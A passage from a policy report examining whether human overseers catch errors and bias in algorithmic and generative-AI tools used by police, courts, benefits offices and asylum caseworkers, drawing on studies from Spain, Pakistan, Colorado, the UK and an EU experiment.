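Spain lets officers raise the risk level but not lower it, clearly because it is worse to leave a woman in danger than to protect one who is safe. But the police have a limited number of officers, and Eticas reports that VioGén's developers set the boundaries between levels partly according to the resources available for protection. The 2025 protocol also tells officers what to do when they cannot provide all the required measures, so the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad evidently expects this to happen.

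In 2021, Spain had about 69,500 active cases, some 8,900 of them at medium risk or above. If officers had raised just 5% of the remaining cases to medium, the group needing closer protection would have grown by about 3,000 women, or a third. Without more staff, the police would have had less time for each woman already in that group. The value of the change would depend on whether officers had picked the women in most danger or had raised levels mainly as a precaution.

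At the first assessment, the rule also prevents officers from lowering a level that is too high. They can correct the error later, because the police regularly reassess cases, within 72 hours at the extreme level and within 30 days at medium.

It is also hard to tell whether officers are right to raise a risk level. Suppose an officer moves a woman from low to high risk, the police watch her home, and nothing happens. The officer may have been wrong about the danger, or the patrols may have kept the man away, and the record would be the same in both cases.

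One-way overrides do more damage where an authority introduces a tool to reduce detention. Imagine an immigration office that used to detain 40 of every 100 people and adopts a tool that recommends detention for 25. Officers accept all 25 recommendations and also detain 15 of the other 75 people, so the office still detains 40. Its decisions now combine the tool's errors with the officers' caution, and it can cite a risk score in 25 of the cases. Something similar may happen without a formal rule. When pretrial officers in the mid-Atlantic city advised departing from the algorithm, they nearly always favoured detention.

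### Why the Allegheny screeners resisted wrong scores

Allegheny's screeners overrode about a third of the labels that made an investigation mandatory, even though they had to ask a supervisor first. Spanish officers changed about one result in twenty, though they could do so on their own judgment. Part of the gap arises because the two rates measure different things. People disagree more with a label that requires an investigation than with results across a whole scale of risk levels, but the work itself also differs.

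Where the information comes from probably matters most. A screener in Allegheny hears the call, which the tool does not use, and can look up the records separately. In Spain, the officer enters the answers from which the software calculates the risk. If a woman is too frightened to mention her husband's threats, the officer does not learn of them and cannot enter them, and the low risk level then seems to confirm the officer's impression. Polish advisers also typed in the answers themselves, so they had little reason to be surprised by the result.

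The two tools' outputs also have different consequences. In Allegheny, screeners still had to choose which families to investigate, and the share they investigated stayed at about 45%. VioGén's risk level triggers mandatory police measures, so an officer who raises it commits colleagues to extra work, while one who leaves it unchanged can say later that the system rated the case as low risk. Albright's explanation for why Kentucky's judges followed lenient advice was that it gave them cover if something went wrong. That would fit here too, but testing it would take interviews or a change in the rules.

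The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also knew things that the algorithm did not, but most of them used this knowledge badly when they overrode it. They had to recognise when a correctly calculated score was misleading about a particular defendant. The Allegheny screeners had an easier task, because the scores were wrong about facts they could look up. Their success is good evidence that experienced staff can make up for faulty data, but much weaker evidence that they can improve on a sound prediction.

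Experience may also matter. The screeners had learned to read the county's records before the tool was introduced in August 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have never had to judge a family without a score, would do as well.

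## Do judges and officials check what generative AI writes for them?

A risk score is a single claim about a person, whereas a summary or draft ruling from generative AI, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contains dozens of claims. Most of them may be right, and whoever signs the text has to find the ones that are wrong. Errors are hard to spot from the wording, because the software describes an invented precedent as fluently as a real one.

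An independent view of the case, which helped the Allegheny screeners to correct wrong scores, protects people less well against errors in a text. A judge can reach the right decision and still sign reasons that cite a judgment nobody ever gave, and the next court may rely on it. To catch the mistake, the judge has to go back to the source, and some mistakes take far more work than others:

| Error in the text | Example | What it takes to find it |
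|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A precedent that does not exist | Searching for it in a legal database |
| Misread source | A real judgment, cited for the opposite of what it held | Reading the judgment |
| Wrong fact | A claimant who fled in 2021 appears to have fled in 2019 | Finding the passage in the file |
| Omission | The summary leaves out an arrest | Reading the whole file |

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because there is no sentence to check. An official who reads a 50-page interview to check that its summary is complete has done most of the work the summary was supposed to save.

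A high error-correction rate can still leave mistakes in most drafts. Suppose a draft contains five errors and a judge has an independent 80% chance of catching each one. She will catch all five only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so about two-thirds of such drafts would still contain at least one mistake. Counting edits as overrides can also mislead, because a judge may rewrite half the sentences for style and leave an invented precedent untouched. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of checking.

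### Orders that US judges withdrew

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained errors of this kind. Julien Neals's ruling in a shareholder lawsuit in New Jersey misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and included made-up quotations. Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

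Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of his chambers. In Wingate's chambers, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. Both judges said each document had gone out before the usual review, and Wingate called this a lapse in human oversight. Neals has since put his ban on generative AI in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

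These cases provide little evidence of how well judges spot errors when they check for them, because by the judges' own account nobody had checked. They do show that oversight can fail before it begins, either because a draft skips review or because the judge does not know that AI contributed to it. In both cases the parties' lawyers found the mistakes, which was possible because the orders were public and their clients had a reason to contest them. Errors that no lawyer checked for would have gone unnoticed, so the two withdrawn orders do not show how common the problem is.

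In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges in the courts they studied, and 112 responded in December 2025. Of the respondents, slightly more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily, and 38% never had. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, ahead of document review at about 16%. The judges preferred tools built into legal databases to general chatbots.

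The 60% figure is based on 112 answers, so sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way. More than three-quarters of the sample did not reply, and judges who use AI may have been more or less willing to answer than those who don't. Only six appeal judges took part.

Many chambers had no firm rules. About 24% of judges had no official policy on AI, another 18% discouraged it without forbidding it, and 20% prohibited it. About 46% said their court administration had not offered training, and another 16% were not sure. About 40% said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, but judges could report only the use they knew about. Before the lawyers complained, for example, Neals would presumably have said that nobody in his chambers used it.

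### A national trial in Pakistan

The largest experiment with generative AI in courts took place in Pakistan, whose trial courts have fewer than two judges per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 22 in the EU. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and tested it with 1,559 judges from 118 courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges.

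JudgeGPT searches a collection of about 128,000 judgments and 943 statutes for the ten passages that best match the judge's question, and gives them to the language model along with the question. The answer cites these passages in footnotes, which the judge can open. This makes invented sources less likely and easier to catch. It helps less with misreadings, because the model can cite a real judgment and still misinterpret it. The search matches keywords and may also miss the relevant precedent.

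A random draw put the judges into three groups:

- 1,197 received JudgeGPT and targeted training, which consisted of six evening lectures and practical assignments on how to use the tool for research, summaries and drafting, and how to check its answers against the sources.
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 took the general course without getting JudgeGPT.

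Targeted training greatly increased use. Judges who received it logged in about 56 times and sent 212 prompts on average, compared with about 10 logins and 25 prompts for those who took the general course. The practical assignments may explain some of the gap, but it kept widening for 40 weeks, long after the course had ended.

Training also led judges to use the tool more for improving and summarising text, and less for open legal questions, than judges who had taken the general course. The risk of invention is greater with open legal questions. Improved text is the easiest to check, because the judge knows what she meant to write. Summaries are harder to check because they can omit things, so classing them as low-risk seems optimistic.

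Across all users, nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the outcome and wanted help wording it. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to work out the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order without much guidance. Checking matters most for this last group and is also hardest, because a judge who has not yet thought the case through has no view of her own to compare with the draft.

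#### More cases, and few more appeals

Courts resolved more cases in districts where a larger share of judges had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in spring 2024. Mehmood and colleagues compared districts rather than individual judges because official statistics count cases by district. In the median district, where that share was about 20%, courts resolved 1,848 more cases in a year than they would have with no such judges, an increase of 6.3% over the average.

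The effect is large enough to call for caution. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them resolved roughly a third more cases. Yet judges with targeted training logged in only about three times a fortnight, and the study found little sign that colleagues without access benefited. The share of trained judges in a district also depended partly on how many had volunteered, which was not random. However, the districts looked similar beforehand and had not been diverging in earlier years, and the result held up in several statistical checks. The finding that courts resolved more cases is therefore fairly well supported, though the exact figure is less certain.

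There were slightly fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases where more judges had the tool, but the difference was less than 1% of the average and could be due to chance. These appeals went to other judges within the same district court system. It will be years before we know how many of the judgments higher courts overturn.

To assess the writing, Mehmood and colleagues collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted during their courses, and used a GPT model to compare opinions written by the same judge before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of pairs from judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% of pairs from judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers who did not know which opinion was which agreed with the model's choice about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%), so the measure captures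 something that lawyers recognise as quality. But the two opinions in each pair came from different cases, so the comparison can show which is clearer or better argued but not whether either gets the evidence wrong. Judges also chose which opinions to submit and may have picked their better ones.

None of this measures whether judges catch the tool's errors. A court can resolve more cases because judges draft faster or because they check less. Whether the losing party appeals depends on whether they can afford to continue and think they might win, and an invented precedent that nobody looks up gives them no reason to appeal. The study's estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves the courts about $38 doesn't account for undetected errors either, because it values the additional cases at what it would cost to hire more judges.

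Conditions for checking were unusually good because Pakistan's Supreme Court had told judges to verify references from JudgeGPT, the training repeated this instruction, and footnotes made the references easy to check. But the trial's main outcomes include no count of how often the tool invented or misstated something, or how often judges opened a footnote before relying on it. Much of the material for such a count exists, since lawyers could look up every case cited in a few hundred of the 4,000 opinions, drawn from all three groups.

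In the later survey, about 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT described themselves as frequent users of generative AI, although only a quarter of all judges had been familiar with such models at the start. The trial therefore compares a purpose-built tool with whatever judges found for themselves, which might include chatbots that had no Pakistani law to draw on. In that case, JudgeGPT could have reduced the number of invented precedents without judges checking any more carefully than before.

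### Draft questions for benefits claims in Colorado

A much smaller trial in the US state of Colorado recorded what officials did with each draft. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, studied claims for unemployment benefits, which depend on why a person left a job. If a worker says she resigned over safety and the employer disputes it, an official called an adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both. The AI tool read the claim, suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to.

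Eight adjudicators worked on old claims that other officials had already decided, so no claimant was at risk. Each handled ten claims a week, using the tool every other week, and was randomly assigned to start with or without it. Each of 200 claims went to four adjudicators, which produced several versions of the questions for the same claim. The trial produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management compared drafts in pairs and chose the one they would rather send, without knowing which had involved AI.

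The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance. Based on the reported statistics, the true effect was probably under a minute in either direction. Adjudicators handled some simple claims faster, but on complex ones, editing took up the time saved. They asked slightly more questions with the tool (4.3 instead of 3.8), and the reviewers saw no clear difference in average quality.

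Adjudicators used 22% of the AI drafts unchanged, discarded about 1% and edited the rest. The reviewers clearly preferred the drafts that adjudicators had worked on to those the AI had written alone. This is the best evidence so far that officials who review generated text improve it, but the adjudicators wrote questions just as good without the tool.

Magesh and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the adjudicators neither trusted the tool too much nor ignored it. That goes somewhat beyond the data. The 22% is worrying only if those drafts contained mistakes, and the trial did not record which drafts did. A preference for the edited version also does not show whether the adjudicator had removed an error or only made the questions more relevant.

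Mistakes in AI-written questions are also easier to correct than mistakes in decision letters. If a question refers to an incident that never happened, the claimant can say so in her reply, whereas the process gives her no chance to correct a false statement in a decision letter unless she appeals.

#### Satisfied users, no measurable gain

An agency that relied on a user survey would have bought the tool, because all eight adjudicators called it useful and said they would use it, six of them regularly. Only half thought it saved time.

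Reviewers preferred the AI's own questions to those that officials had sent at the time in 54% of comparisons and preferred the officials' questions in 31%, although with only 90 comparisons this could be chance. But they also preferred the questions that the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the old ones, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators therefore improved on past practice without AI. They may have been better than average, and they had no backlog to clear and knew that someone would read their work.

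We can only guess why the adjudicators liked the tool anyway. They may have noticed how quickly a finished draft appeared but not how long they spent editing it, since the editing is spread over several minutes and feels like ordinary work. Some may also have valued not having to start from a blank page, which is a real benefit even if it saves no time. Liking a tool does not mean checking it well. Magesh and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

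The trial had only eight participants, so it provides little evidence about adjudicators in general. The agency chose them partly for their interest and availability, and most were experienced. Two said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with AI. Their unaided drafts had been weaker than their colleagues', but their drafts with AI were as good. Magesh and colleagues conclude that the tool may help less experienced staff and make decisions more consistent. That is plausible, but it rests on two people whom the researchers grouped by what they said about the tool.

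The lack of time pressure matters even more for whether adjudicators check the drafts. An adjudicator with ten practice claims a week has time to edit each draft, but with a queue of several hundred might send far more than 22% of drafts unedited. An agency would most want to use the tool when queues are that long.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses generative AI under that kind of pressure. One tool summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the caseworker who decides the claim. Another searches and summarises the ministry's information about conditions in the claimant's country. An error in either could matter a great deal, since a claim may depend on whether the claimant's account is consistent.

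The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots from May to December 2024. Caseworkers given AI summaries of interviews took 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript than a comparison group. An AI search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Caseworkers logged these times themselves, and the ministry chose the participating units based on availability.

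Specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker saw it, and removed from the pilot the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. This was a sensible way to protect claimants, but the pilot therefore did not test whether caseworkers would have noticed the problems themselves. When the ministry later reviewed a sample of decisions, about the same share passed in both groups. It concluded that the tool had not affected quality, but this conclusion applies only to summaries that specialists had already checked.

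The summaries also gave no page references, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence therefore had to search the transcript to check it, and some caseworkers said that this was why they saved little time. Of the 26 who answered a survey, about six were not fully confident in the summaries' content. Those interviewed said that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence, because people can rarely tell how much something they have read has shaped their view.

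In April 2026 the ministry introduced interview summaries for all asylum caseworkers. A member of parliament had asked how it would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching them. The minister, Alex Norris, replied in the written answer *Asylum* (2026) that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks on decisions cover whether they considered every document. He did not mention any check of each summary like the one in the pilot, and the caseworker had become the main safeguard.

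If caseworkers read the full transcript as well as the summary, it is not obvious how the summary saves them 23 minutes. Those who read the transcript weeks ago may need only a reminder, and some in the pilot did use the summary as a refresher. Or caseworkers may read the transcript less closely because they have the summary. The pilot's figures cannot separate these explanations, though software that recorded which pages a caseworker opened could help.

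#### What later checks found

The Open Rights Group, a British organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, obtained some results from after the introduction. According to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an October 2026 news report by the Electronic Immigration Network, ministry experts checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed a first assessment. The experts examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30, about 15% of the 203.

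Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but it is unclear what counted as a failure, so the tool may have got worse or the experts may have been stricter. The sample covers about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. If the sample is typical and 15% is the right figure, around 10,000 faulty summaries reached caseworkers in four months. Nobody has published how many the caseworkers noticed, or how many of the faults were serious enough to affect a decision.

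There is even less evidence on the search tool. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* finds no quality control of the text the tool generates, and the ministry confirmed in August 2026 that it had stopped testing the tool. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it regularly monitors how the tools perform. The ministry has promised to publish new evaluations. The independent inspector of borders and immigration, who had already found the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools to be mixed, is considering an investigation.

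The campaigners also point out that the ministry made 42% fewer initial asylum decisions per month after April 2026 than a year earlier, and that claimants waited 29% longer between interview and decision. Slower decisions are a bad sign for a tool meant to save time, but they do not show that it failed, because a shortage of staff would slow decisions with or without AI. The inspector has reported that 882 officials had left, according to *Großbritannien* in the Austrian magazine ZurZeit.

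According to the same article, the inspector found signs that staff had improperly used Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum interviews and decision letters. As with the intern in New Jersey, a review of the approved tools would not detect this.

Claimants could catch some of the errors, since they know what they said. But the Open Rights Group reports that the ministry does not tell them when it uses AI in their case, and that they cannot see or correct the summaries. Unemployed people in Poland were in a similar position when advisers hid the questionnaire from them. A refused claimant may find a mistake if it appears in the decision letter, but the letter would not show a mistake that only affected how the caseworker read the file.

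Some of these cases go on to immigration judges, who may be using AI as well. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges have been trained on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot. They are allowed to use it to summarise evidence, build timelines, list the issues in dispute and fill in decision templates, but not for analysis. This limit is hard to follow because deciding which issues are in dispute is already part of analysing a case.

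Judges may also ask the software whether a finished decision covers everything raised in the evidence and in summaries of the parties' arguments. This could catch oversights by a judge who has two weeks to write. But if the judge and the software both rely on a summary that left out a witness, the check won't reveal the omission. Only someone who goes back to the original documents would find it.

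## Does a human overseer prevent discrimination?

Discrimination rarely shows in a single case, unlike an omitted witness, which an official can find by rereading the file. A caseworker who turns down an Italian applicant may see nothing wrong until she compares the file with those of similar German applicants the office accepted. Article 14 still relies on her to notice discrimination, because it aims to protect fundamental rights. *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that an overseer's task clearly goes beyond catching errors of accuracy. The EDPS also includes promoting fairness in its definition of effective oversight.

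### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals stop a discriminatory AI. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), it asked 1,411 people in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants. Half worked in human resources (HR) and decided whom to hire, while the rest worked in retail banking and decided whom to lend to.

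The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done both tasks. For the job, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could, and they completed 61 on average. For the loan, they learned that a lender might give them 100 points (worth €4.30), which would grow to 300, and decided how much, if any, they would pay back. On average they returned 108 points.

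The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI model to predict who would be in the top 30%. The discriminatory AI used each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and score on a questionnaire about motivation and confidence, which stood in for an interview. It gave men much better grades than women and Germans slightly better grades than Italians. The fair AI used the same information except gender and nationality.

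Each professional first stated which characteristics they preferred in an applicant, then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. One group saw only the applicants' characteristics. The other two also saw an AI's grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told these professionals whether their AI took gender and nationality into account, and warned those using the discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

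HR professionals earned four points for every sum that a person they hired solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points. Bankers received what a borrower paid back. Both groups therefore had a financial reason to follow an AI that predicted well, even if it discriminated.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Correct sums by the people they hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
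| Correct sums if they had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Points repaid by the people they lent to | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid if they had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Professionals did not follow either system very often, and they followed both at the same rate. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the widest gap in the experiment, they chose the better-rated one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Their own judgment was no better than chance, and having an AI did not improve it.

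Ignoring the discriminatory AI cost HR professionals about 84 cents and bankers about 43 cents on average, so they may not have thought its advice worth much attention. The table probably also overstates the quality of the advice, because the models scored the same people whose results they were trained on.

#### What happened to women and Italians

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. The estimates imply that when a man and a woman were otherwise alike, they chose the woman about 54% of the time, although about half of the professionals had said they preferred men. With the fair AI, the gap between women and men disappeared.

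Accounts of the discriminatory AI's effect differ. A 2024 conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that women's advantage turned into a disadvantage. The detailed analysis in the 2025 report finds that this happened only among male professionals, while overall women's advantage shrank. In both accounts, the AI shifted choices towards men and the overseers did not cancel the shift.

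The results for nationality are less favourable to the fair AI. Professionals without AI slightly favoured Germans, though whether the difference is statistically significant depends on which other variables are in the statistical model. The discriminatory AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI ignored nationality but did not change German professionals' bias against Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the discriminatory AI influenced German or Italian professionals more, so the experiment is weak evidence about who is most easily influenced.

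The fair AI also closed the gender gap only on average. Professionals who had said they preferred women still chose more women than their colleagues did, and those who preferred men chose more men. If half of an office's staff favour men and half favour women, its overall figures can look balanced even though each applicant's chances depend on who reviews the application.

A fair AI could even make a prejudiced person's discrimination more consistent, according to a theory that Gaudeul and colleagues take from the economist T. A. Khan. Suppose a woman would do seven units of work and a man six, and the employer hires a woman only if she is at least two units better. An accurate AI would show him that she is only one unit better, so he would always reject her, whereas without it he would sometimes overestimate her lead and hire her. In the experiment, stated preferences affected choices about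 equally with and without AI, so there was no consistent sign of this effect. But participants barely used the AI, so the theory remains largely untested.

#### "Largely ignored", but still influential

The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early account from the team behind the study, stated that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" in line with their own discriminatory preferences. Despite the apparent conflict, a figure of 55% is consistent with both this statement and the later conclusion that overseers failed to stop the AI from discriminating. The advice usually made no difference, and when it did, it was as likely to come from the discriminatory system as from the fair one.

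A small influence can still matter across many decisions. If professionals choose 540 women and 460 men in 1,000 otherwise equal pairs, and an AI's influence shifts this to 500 of each, 40 jobs or loans go to men instead of women. Low reliance on AI limits the damage from a biased tool, but it is a wasteful safeguard because it limits the benefit of a good tool just as much.

The professionals also seem to have forgotten or disregarded what they knew about the AI. Before they started, they had to answer a question about whether it discriminated, yet afterwards those with the fair AI rated it no fairer than the others rated theirs. People who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. An authority that asks its staff whether a tool is fair, or how much they use it, may learn very little.

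#### The employer's interests came first

Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the professionals. Some said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. One German banker asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most didn't know whether their employer had an organised way to prevent discrimination.

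With only 13 participants, all volunteers, the interviews cannot show how common such views are. But they may explain why the warning about the discriminatory AI had so little effect. An employee who thinks her job is to carry out company policy may not see it as her task to object. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that decision-makers do not necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm, perhaps because they place the responsibility elsewhere.

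The professionals believed they could judge an individual's circumstances and interview performance better than an AI. Their results in the experiment don't support this, though they had no chance to meet the people they were assessing. They also asked for feedback on whether their decisions had been right and for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

In a separate workshop, specialists in AI, ethics and design questioned whether leaving out gender and nationality makes a system fair. The fair AI still used income, for example, so it could disadvantage women if they earn less than equally capable men, even though it had no data on gender. The specialists and a group of Commission policymakers both wanted more attention to the results of decisions and less to whether people had followed the rules.

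### From hiring to courts and agencies

The experiment is useful evidence for the AI Act because its participants were working professionals, most of whom had used decision support systems, and the Act also lists recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. It shows that experienced people can know that a system discriminates without following it any less.

Its design differs from how public decisions are made. The professionals had to pick one of two people, whereas a benefits official applies legal criteria to each claim and can approve more than one. The professionals were also anonymous, gave no reasons and faced no appeal. A judge who has to justify a decision in public may be more careful, at least about discrimination that would show in the written reasons.

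Unlike the Allegheny call screeners, they also had no information about an applicant beyond what was already in the AI's grades, except for the gender and nationality that the fair AI ignored. A caseworker with a full file is more likely to notice that a score is wrong, but the file doesn't show how the tool treats other groups.

The most important difference from the JRC experiment may be how much people rely on the tool. Spanish police officers reportedly keep VioGén's risk level in 95% of cases. If a tool followed that often discriminates, far more of its bias will reach the final decisions than in the experiment. The direction of the professionals' own bias is the result least likely to apply elsewhere, since people who favour women for a job adding sums may treat women quite differently in an asylum interview.

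### Following advice that fits a stereotype

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. The first two involved 605 and 904 citizens, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants.

In the first experiment, participants received a prediction about how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Those told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to stick to it, which is evidence against the idea that people trust machines too readily. The other two experiments confirmed this result.

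That result shows no more deference to a machine than to a human expert. It is often read as evidence against automation bias, but people could still rely too much on both, and an official who accepts wrong advice harms the applicant whether the advice came from a machine or a person.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background to test for selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference. An early version of the paper, based on these two experiments, concluded that this selective adherence undermines the promise of neutral algorithms.

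The experiment with civil servants did not reproduce the ethnic pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made the civil servants unusually alert to discrimination. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk model that took nationality into account, and the experiment took place shortly after the scandal had dominated the news.

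This is plausible, and it fits an experiment by Jussupow and colleagues (2021), cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased AI. But civil servants may also differ from other citizens, or may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, and the finding among citizens could have been due to chance. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test on civil servants from before the scandal.

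*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust.

Part of this finding is true almost by definition, because an officer who already wants to send a patrol to the station will "follow" a recommendation to send one there even if she ignores the software. Cases where the officer and the software disagree are more informative. Selten and colleagues point out that officers who trust their own judgment can reject faulty advice, but that this same trust leaves a fair system with little power to correct their prejudices. The study is only indirect evidence about discrimination, since it concerned agreement with professional intuition,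 which need not involve a stereotype.

The JRC experiment, carried out after both Dutch studies had appeared, gives mixed evidence of selective adherence. If participants had followed the discriminatory AI mainly when it matched their own preferences, its bias in favour of men would have had the most effect on those who already preferred men. Participants' stated preferences would then have predicted their choices better with the AI than without it, but the predictions were about equally accurate. However, the AI had a stronger effect on male professionals, which does suggest selective adherence.

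Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that professionals followed the discriminatory AI more often when its bias matched their own preferences. That can happen without selective adherence. If the AI gives men better grades, a man who prefers male applicants will agree with it more often than a colleague who prefers women, even if the advice influences both of them equally.

There is good evidence that people bring their own preferences to AI-assisted decisions. The evidence that they give advice more weight when it fits an ethnic or gender stereotype is much weaker. It comes largely from one of the two Dutch experiments that tested for this effect, while the other, which used civil servants, did not find it.

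### Two ways to discriminate, and two remedies

An overseer can let a tool's bias pass or add a bias of her own. Suppose a benefits office investigates claims for fraud, and claims from immigrants and other residents are equally sound:

| | Tool flags immigrants / others | Officials investigate immigrants / others |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's bias passes | 30% / 20% | 30% / 20% |
| Officials add a bias | 20% / 20% | 30% / 20% |
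| The two biases offset each other | 30% / 20% | 25% / 25% |

The first two offices have identical results but need different remedies. In the first, the provider or the office has to correct the tool, ideally before anyone uses it. Telling staff to watch for its bias is a weak substitute, because the JRC's professionals had that information. Removing gender or nationality may not be enough, because other facts can stand in for them. Someone therefore has to compare the tool's outputs for different groups. Correcting a tool can also make it less accurate. Following the fair AI would have produced 61 correct sums per person hired instead of 65, a loss that an employer interested only in performance would want to avoid.

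In the second office, a fairer tool would change little because the tool already treats both groups alike. The office has to look at what its officials do with the output. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations review overrides for bias, let users justify them and audit the final decisions. Reviewers should compare cases that received the same recommendation, because in such cases Kentucky's judges treated Black and white defendants differently and Virginia's judges were more lenient to white defendants.

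A good tool may sometimes reduce human bias as well. Gaudeul and colleagues cite field experiments in technology recruitment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2023), in which AI helped close the gender gap, partly by correcting evaluators' beliefs about women. This is a reason for an office to try a fair tool, but not to stop checking the decisions.

The third office would pass an audit of its final figures, even though both the tool and the staff discriminate. Officials drop some of the immigrants the tool flagged and add other residents it did not flag, and nothing ensures that they pick the right people in either group. The office can detect this only if it stores the tool's original output with each decision.

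Detecting bias also requires enough cases. A 54 to 46 split, like the one in the JRC experiment, can be distinguished from chance only after about 600 choices between a man and a woman who are otherwise alike. An official who made ten such choices a week would need more than a year to reach that number, so a supervisor looking for a bias of this size will usually have to combine the decisions of many officials.

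## Which safeguards have been tested, and which helped?

Comparing many officials' decisions can reveal a bias, but only after the decisions have affected people. Courts and lawmakers often prefer safeguards that apply while the official is still looking at the output: a written warning, an explanation, a right to change the result or a second check. Researchers have tested all four, though mostly on laypeople.

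### Written warnings

The best-known warning comes from Wisconsin. A judge there sentenced a man named Loomis after reading a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The developer, Northpointe, treats the calculation as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument but required a written notice in every pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score. Under the judgment, which FindLaw reproduces, the notice has to tell the judge that:

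- the developer does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation for Wisconsin;
- Northpointe developed it for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

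The notice must also list limits on how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely serve the sentence in the community.

A judge should know all of this, but it helps little in assessing a particular score. Only the caution about minority offenders suggests which way a score might be wrong, and none of the cautions indicates by how much.

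*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether the Wisconsin warnings change decisions. The experiment used 878 laypeople in the US who had served on juries or had similar experience, and 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their decisions on whether to grant bail. Participants also became no better at identifying who had reoffended.

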